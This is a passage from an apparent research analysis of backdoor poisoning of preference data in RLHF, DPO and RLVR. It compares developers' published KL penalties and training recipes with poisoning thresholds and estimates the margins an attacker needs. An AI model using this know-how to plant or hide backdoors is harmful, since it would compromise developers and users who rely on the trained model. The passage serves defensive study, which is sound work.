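A direct test would train one SFT model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then run PPO with all four combinations of starting policy and reference. Suppose the reward margin is 2, $\beta$ is 1, and the clean and poisoned SFT models produce the target on 1% and 20% of triggered prompts, respectively. If PPO reaches its optimum, the target rate should be about 7% with the clean reference and 65% with the poisoned one, whichever checkpoint PPO started from. If runs with the same reference but different starting policies end with very different rates, they were too short or PPO sampled the target too rarely to reach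 the optimum. Repeating the four runs with an unpoisoned reward model would show whether a clean reference can remove a backdoor planted during SFT, provided that triggered prompts remain in the training set.

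## Penalties and reference models in published production recipes

A poisoning threshold measured in a research pipeline is useful to a developer only if the developer's own pipeline restrains the policy about as much. Some developers have published their settings, which they chose for quality and stability. These settings vary widely, and the PPO coefficients alone span a factor of 200.

Six developer reports contain much of the information needed for a comparison. Ouyang and colleagues describe OpenAI's InstructGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant. *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cover Meta's open models. *Baichuan 2* (2023) comes from the Chinese company Baichuan, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) comes from a Japanese open-model project. A dash in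 the table marks a missing value.

| Model | Algorithm | KL coefficient | Reference model | Rounds | Optimisation budget | Realised KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | PPO with a pretraining loss | 0.02, on unscaled rewards | SFT model | One stage after SFT | 256,000 responses, in batches of 512 | — |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | PPO | 0.001, on unscaled rewards | Initial policy | — | About 506,000 distinct prompts | Typically under 100 |
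| Llama 2 (2023) | Best-of-n, then PPO | 0.01 (7B, 13B) or 0.005 (34B, 70B), on whitened rewards | "Original policy" | Five versions | 200 to 400 batches of 512 | — |
| Baichuan 2 (2023) | PPO | 0.2, decaying to 0.005 | Frozen checkpoint | — | 350 iterations | — |
| Llama 3 (2024) | DPO with a likelihood term | 0.1 | Probably that round's SFT model | Several | Learning rate $10^{-5}$, fewer steps than SFT | — |
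| LLM-jp-4 (2026) | DPO | 0.5 | SFT model | One stage after SFT | Peak learning rate $9\times10^{-7}$ | — |

Realised KL is the figure most useful for judging a poisoning experiment, and only Anthropic's row has one.

### What the PPO penalties did

Anthropic's researchers wrote that their KL penalty likely had a very minor impact during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary". With a coefficient of 0.001 and a KL typically below 100, the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. They used the preference model's raw score as the reward, so a difference of 0.1 between two responses corresponds to a predicted 52.5% preference for the higher-scoring one.

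OpenAI's evidence suggests the opposite. When Ouyang and colleagues varied the KL coefficient and asked people to rate the results, 0 and 2 did poorly, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The size of the reward model may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, while Anthropic trained preference models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were more robust to optimisation. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of the two methods on open models, reports a similar pattern. PPO with 70-billion-parameter reward models improved when the coefficient fell from 0.05 to 0.0325, but PPO with smaller reward models did not.

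A reward model that PPO can't easily exploit by accident may still learn a planted trigger, and Rando and Tramèr's 13B reward models were about as badly inverted as their 7B ones. A developer who cuts the KL coefficient $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325 because the reward model is better also raises the shift that a poisoned margin $m$ produces, $m/\beta$, by 54%.

Meta's researchers considered the penalty useful for stable training and for limiting overoptimisation of the reward model. They whitened the reward scores partly to balance them against the penalty, and halved the coefficient for their two larger policies. Baichuan's coefficient fell from 0.2 to 0.005 during the run. With the poisoned margins estimated for Rando and Tramèr's reward models, the starting value would keep a backdoor rare and the final value would hardly affect it, so how much of the run took place near each value matters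 more than the values themselves.

### Recipes that loosen or drop the penalty

LLM-jp-4's DPO coefficient of 0.5 is five times Llama 3's, so the two DPO recipes in the table don't show a move towards weaker penalties. Two developers are too few to establish a trend, however.

However, a weaker penalty can improve quality. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a sweep with online DPO, in which the policy generates new responses during training and a judge ranks them. As $\beta$ fell from 0.1 to 0.002, peak quality, as rated by a stronger "gold" judge, rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo points. The recorded KL at those peaks rose from 0.061 to 0.887. These KL values are approximate because they come from smoothed curves, but the fiftyfold cut in the coefficient seems to have raised the realised KL only about fifteenfold. The sweep used clean preferences, and its results don't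 show what level of divergence is safe.

Some reinforcement learning recipes drop the KL penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 4* of his course on post-training, gives 0.01 to 0.1 as an illustrative range for PPO's KL coefficient but treats the KL term in GRPO as optional. *Financial Numerical Prediction and Allocation as Token Generation* (2026), a research project, sets GRPO's KL coefficient to zero. The reason it gives, taken from an earlier recipe called DAPO, is that a penalty for moving away from the reference model works against the reward in short, structured tasks.

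The project replaces the penalty with three other limits. It clips updates asymmetrically, makes at most three passes over the data, and stops early when the KL from the policy that generated the responses reaches 0.03. That policy is a very recent checkpoint, so this limit, like the clipping in PPO and GRPO, doesn't bound the total distance from the SFT model. This is one specialised project, and it reports DAPO's finding second-hand, so it illustrates the argument for dropping the penalty but doesn't show how common the practice is.

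*Backdoors in RLVR*, published at ACL in July 2026, tests an attack in a setting of this kind. Its training objective has no KL term or reference model, and the verl library used for the experiments leaves the KL term off by default, so the runs probably had no reference penalty. The policies started as finished chat models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, and clipping and the optimisation budget were the main limits on how far training could move them.

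The attack added 200 poisoned prompts to between 8,000 and 13,000 clean ones. Averaged over five models and three tasks, the attack success rate with the trigger rose from 14% before training to 69% after. Safety scores without the trigger stayed within a point of those for models trained on clean data alone. The success rate favors the attacker because it counts a prompt as a success if any of eight sampled answers is harmful. The same 200 prompts worked about equally well with different amounts of clean data.

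The experiments don't establish that the missing penalty caused this result, because they include no matching run with a KL term. Refusals also lost the reward on poisoned prompts, so the margin in favour of answering was large from the start. The study does show that starting from an aligned model, without a penalty for moving away from it, does not stop this attack.

### What closed laboratories disclose

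InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 assistant are old models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a KL coefficient or a reference checkpoint for the models it sells today. However, OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers run DPO on some models and choose $\beta$.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports runs on GPT-4.1 mini through this service, at coefficients of 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 2. The paper plots the reciprocal under the same symbol, so a larger $\beta$ in its plots means a weaker penalty. Each run used 438 preference pairs per epoch for three epochs, and every pair favoured the same side of an issue. As with consistently flipped labels, the coefficient mainly affects how long each pair keeps contributing gradient. At 0.05, a pair loses half its initial gradient after 22 nats of movement, and at 2 it does so after about half a nat.

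A company that buys preference data and tunes a model through such a service therefore chooses its own penalty, so it cannot judge its exposure to poisoned pairs from OpenAI's internal settings.

### Coefficients and their units

In the running example, the reference model produces the target 1% of the time, and PPO's optimum produces it 50% of the time when the margin is $4.6\beta$. We can therefore calculate the margin an attacker needs to reach 50% from each published coefficient.

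| Setting | KL coefficient | Margin needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 70B reward models | 0.0325 | 0.15 |
| TRL's default | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Dai and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Baichuan 2, start and end | 0.2 to 0.005 | 0.92 to 0.02 |

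The estimated margins in Rando and Tramèr's reward models were 0.23 at 0.5% poisoning and 0.69 at 5%. With any developer's coefficient in the table, except Baichuan's in early training, the policy would learn even the weaker backdoor if PPO reached its optimum. With those coefficients, only limited exploration or short training could have prevented this.

Rando and Tramèr did not report their KL coefficient, so it is unclear whether their penalty was stronger than those in these recipes. If they used 0.1, as Dai and colleagues did with the same code, their penalty was five times InstructGPT's and a hundred times Anthropic's. Their 5% threshold would then be too high for developers with weaker penalties and would understate the risk. If they used 0.01 or 0.02, the two values found in other configuration files for that code, their penalty was in the middle of the production range and the coefficient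 introduces little bias.

Llama 2 whitened its rewards, so its margins are in standard deviations of the score and the comparison is less exact. A coefficient of 0.01 on whitened rewards restrains the policy as much as 0.1 on raw ones only if the raw scores have a standard deviation of 10. A reward model that agrees with people about as often as Rando and Tramèr's did would probably have a standard deviation nearer 1, unless it was badly overconfident. Llama 2's penalty therefore probably restrained the policy less than a Safe-RLHF run's would at 0.1.

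*Unpacking DPO and PPO* also found that PPO was fairly robust to large differences in the range of reward scores. However, a difference in scale that does not harm clean training could still change a poisoning threshold.

DPO coefficients are easier to compare. Pathmanathan and colleagues' usual coefficient of 0.1 matches Llama 3's but constrains the model much less than LLM-jp-4's 0.5. A flipped pair loses half its initial gradient after 11 nats in the poisoning study and after 2.2 nats in LLM-jp-4's recipe. For recipes like LLM-jp-4's, a DPO threshold measured at 0.1 is probably too low and so overstates the risk.

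PPO and DPO coefficients aren't interchangeable. *HelpSteer* (2023), which introduces a preference dataset from Nvidia, includes baselines trained with both methods from the same SFT model. The coefficient was 0.005 for PPO and 0.2 for DPO, a fortyfold difference. If HelpSteer's choices are a guide, Pathmanathan and colleagues' comparison, which set both coefficients to 0.1, constrained PPO much more tightly than usual and DPO slightly more loosely. That would make PPO look more resistant to poisoning than it is, although the two policies ended up similarly poisoned.

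### Reference models and rounds

InstructGPT's reference model was better protected from poisoning than Rando and Tramèr's, which came from SFT on partly poisoned data. OpenAI made InstructGPT's reference by fine-tuning GPT-3 for two epochs on demonstrations, with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in, so an attacker who controlled only comparison pairs could not have altered it. Rando and Tramèr's poisoning threshold is therefore probably too low for a developer who keeps demonstrations and comparisons apart. The bias may be small, since their attack also worked when the SFT data was clean.

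Llama 2's reference model was more exposed to poisoning. Meta trained the early versions by best-of-n selection, which it calls rejection sampling. It added PPO only after the fourth version, starting from a checkpoint already trained by selection. The paper describes the reference only as the "original policy", but it was probably this checkpoint. If the reward model had been poisoned, selection could have contaminated the checkpoint before PPO began. A single PPO run from an SFT model therefore overestimates the poisoning threshold for a pipeline like this.

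Meta also trained its smaller models on responses selected from the 70B model. A backdoor in the large model could have passed to the smaller ones through these supervised examples if the prompts included the trigger. No KL penalty would have limited the transfer at that stage.

Production recipes also tend to have more rounds, often resetting the reference model in each one, as *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) notes. The PPO and DPO poisoning studies mostly trained for one round, while Llama 2 went through five versions and Llama 3 through several rounds. Fewer rounds keep the policy closer to the original model, so the poisoning thresholds from these studies are likely to be too high for production.

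With a coefficient of 0.01 or less, the KL penalty already permits a large shift in one round, so resetting the reference model adds little. Extra rounds then help the attacker mainly through exploration. If one round raises the target from 1% to 5% of triggered responses, the next starts with five times as many examples for the reward model to reinforce.

This accumulation would be limited if an attacker contributed to only one batch of preference data, because later batches would dilute it. Meta also seems to have restarted each version of Llama 2 from the base model, which would discard a backdoor stored in the previous version's weights. But after the third version, Meta began reusing the best samples from every earlier version, so a poisoned response chosen early could have stayed in the training data for the rest of the project.

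### Training length and the source of prompts

The PPO studies trained for less time than the published recipes. Rando and Tramèr's main runs made one pass over about 42,000 prompts. InstructGPT's policies generated 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, roughly eight per prompt, and Llama 2's generated between 102,000 and 205,000 responses.

At 5% poisoning, Rando and Tramèr's policy was trained on a triggered prompt about 2,130 times. InstructGPT's budget would provide the same number at a poisoning rate of 0.8%, and Llama 2's at 1% to 2%. These equivalents assume that only the number of encounters matters, but Rando and Tramèr concluded that the rate matters more. Still, a second epoch lowered the threshold in their experiments, so a threshold measured with one epoch is probably too high for an eight-epoch recipe.

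The source of the prompts could cancel this effect. Rando and Tramèr's attack relies on developers reusing the annotators' prompts for PPO, but OpenAI trained InstructGPT's policies on prompts from customers. An annotator who typed an invented trigger word into comparison data could not have added it to those prompts. The attacker would also have had to be a customer, or choose a trigger that customers already used.

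Anthropic's recipe fell in between. It reused 137,000 prompts from its comparison data and added 369,000 written by a language model. If the model never copied a trigger found in 5% of the human prompts, the trigger would have appeared in only about 1.4% of the combined set. But the model wrote each new prompt after seeing about ten human ones. At a 5% trigger rate, ten randomly chosen prompts have a 40% chance of including the trigger at least once, and a language model may well imitate an odd suffix. However, Anthropic chose high-quality examples, which might have excluded such prompts.

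For DPO, by contrast, the poisoning experiments trained for longer than the production recipes. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained for two to five epochs, while HelpSteer's DPO baselines ran for one. Meta reports that Llama 3's DPO stage took fewer optimiser steps than SFT. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study that tuned Llama models to match particular groups' values, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss generally came after the first epoch.

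LLM-jp-4's peak learning rate was also about a sixteenth of that in the DPO poisoning study. It held that peak for only a fifth of the run, and its average rate was less than half the peak. The poisoning study trained small adapters, so the learning rates can't be compared directly. Still, the extra epochs in the research runs let the model move further from the reference model. Thresholds that depend on those epochs, including the 0.5% figure for selected pairs, are probably too low for a developer who stops after one.

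Llama 3's recipe also includes a likelihood term on preferred responses. As in ORPO, this term may favour the attacker, but the poisoning studies that used plain DPO did not measure this effect.

Poisoning rates from research are hard to apply to production training because the datasets differ in size. HelpSteer puts the training data for Llama 2's 70B chat model at 1.4 million comparison pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of them would take 7,000 pairs, compared with about 212 in the research dataset. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as *LLM Hypnosis* and *Backdoors in RLVR* suggest, a larger dataset could be vulnerable at a much lower poisoning rate.

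### Whether research overstates or understates the risk

The best argument that research overstates the risk is that developers would refuse to ship some of the policies it produces. The poisoning studies fix the number of epochs in advance, and some of Pathmanathan and colleagues' policies were probably overtrained. Meta stopped its PPO runs early using held-out prompts and tested major versions with human judges. OpenAI kept its policy close to its pretraining text by adding a pretraining loss with a weight of 27.8, using eight times as many pretraining examples as PPO responses. Neither company was looking for backdoors, but each of these steps also limits how far a poisoned preference can shift the policy. If the reinforcement learning prompts come from a separate source, a rare trigger may never reach the policy.

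Supporters of this view can add that the research models are small and easily moved, but the evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic's researchers had more trouble stabilising smaller policies, although they attributed this to a mismatch with the preference models, which had learned from a much larger model's responses. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, attack success on the maths task fell from 74% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 64% for the 14-billion-parameter one. But when Anthropic trained policies from 13 million to 52 billion parameters with the same preference models, reward rose with the square root of the KL at roughly the same rate for all of them. A given distance from the starting policy therefore seems to give a similar gain in reward at any size.

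Large models can also change too much under a weak KL penalty. In *Cultivating Pluralism*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained toward one particular set of values with DPO at $\beta=0.05$ collapsed into counting and repeating itself. The researchers had to raise $\beta$ to 0.2 for that run but kept the 8-billion-parameter model at 0.05. Developers shouldn't rely on a model's size to keep it stable, though one failure doesn't show that large models are less stable in general.

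The opposite argument, that research understates the risk, rests mainly on PPO. Developers used coefficients as low as 0.001, trained for several times as many responses, repeated the process over several rounds and sometimes used a partly optimised checkpoint as the reference. Each difference favours the attacker, and some compound. For example, many rounds with a light penalty give the policy freedom to adopt the target and repeated chances to find it. Some newer recipes remove the reference penalty, and the one poisoning study in such a setting succeeded with 200 prompts. Better reward models also increase the risk by making a lighter penalty attractive.

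For PPO, research seems more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it, as long as triggered prompts reach the reinforcement learning stage. In InstructGPT's pipeline, prompts containing an invented trigger would not have reached it. The best-known threshold, 5%, comes from a short run whose penalty was no looser than a typical developer's. For DPO, the thresholds from long runs at $\beta=0.1$ probably overstate the risk to a developer who trains for one epoch, and more so at LLM-jp-4's coefficient. For recipes like Meta's, it is unclear whether these thresholds overstate or understate the risk, because Llama 3 adds a likelihood term and trains in repeated rounds.

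Nobody appears to have poisoned preference data and then trained a model with a published developer recipe from start to finish. InstructGPT's recipe would be a practical choice because its main settings are public. An experimenter could use the released poisoned reward models and run PPO with a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.02 for 256,000 responses, about six times the length of Rando and Tramèr's main runs. The experiment would have two arms, with the trigger in the PPO prompts of only one. If a backdoor at 1% poisoning appeared only in that arm, developers could gain more protection by controlling where PPO prompts come from than by raising $\beta$.
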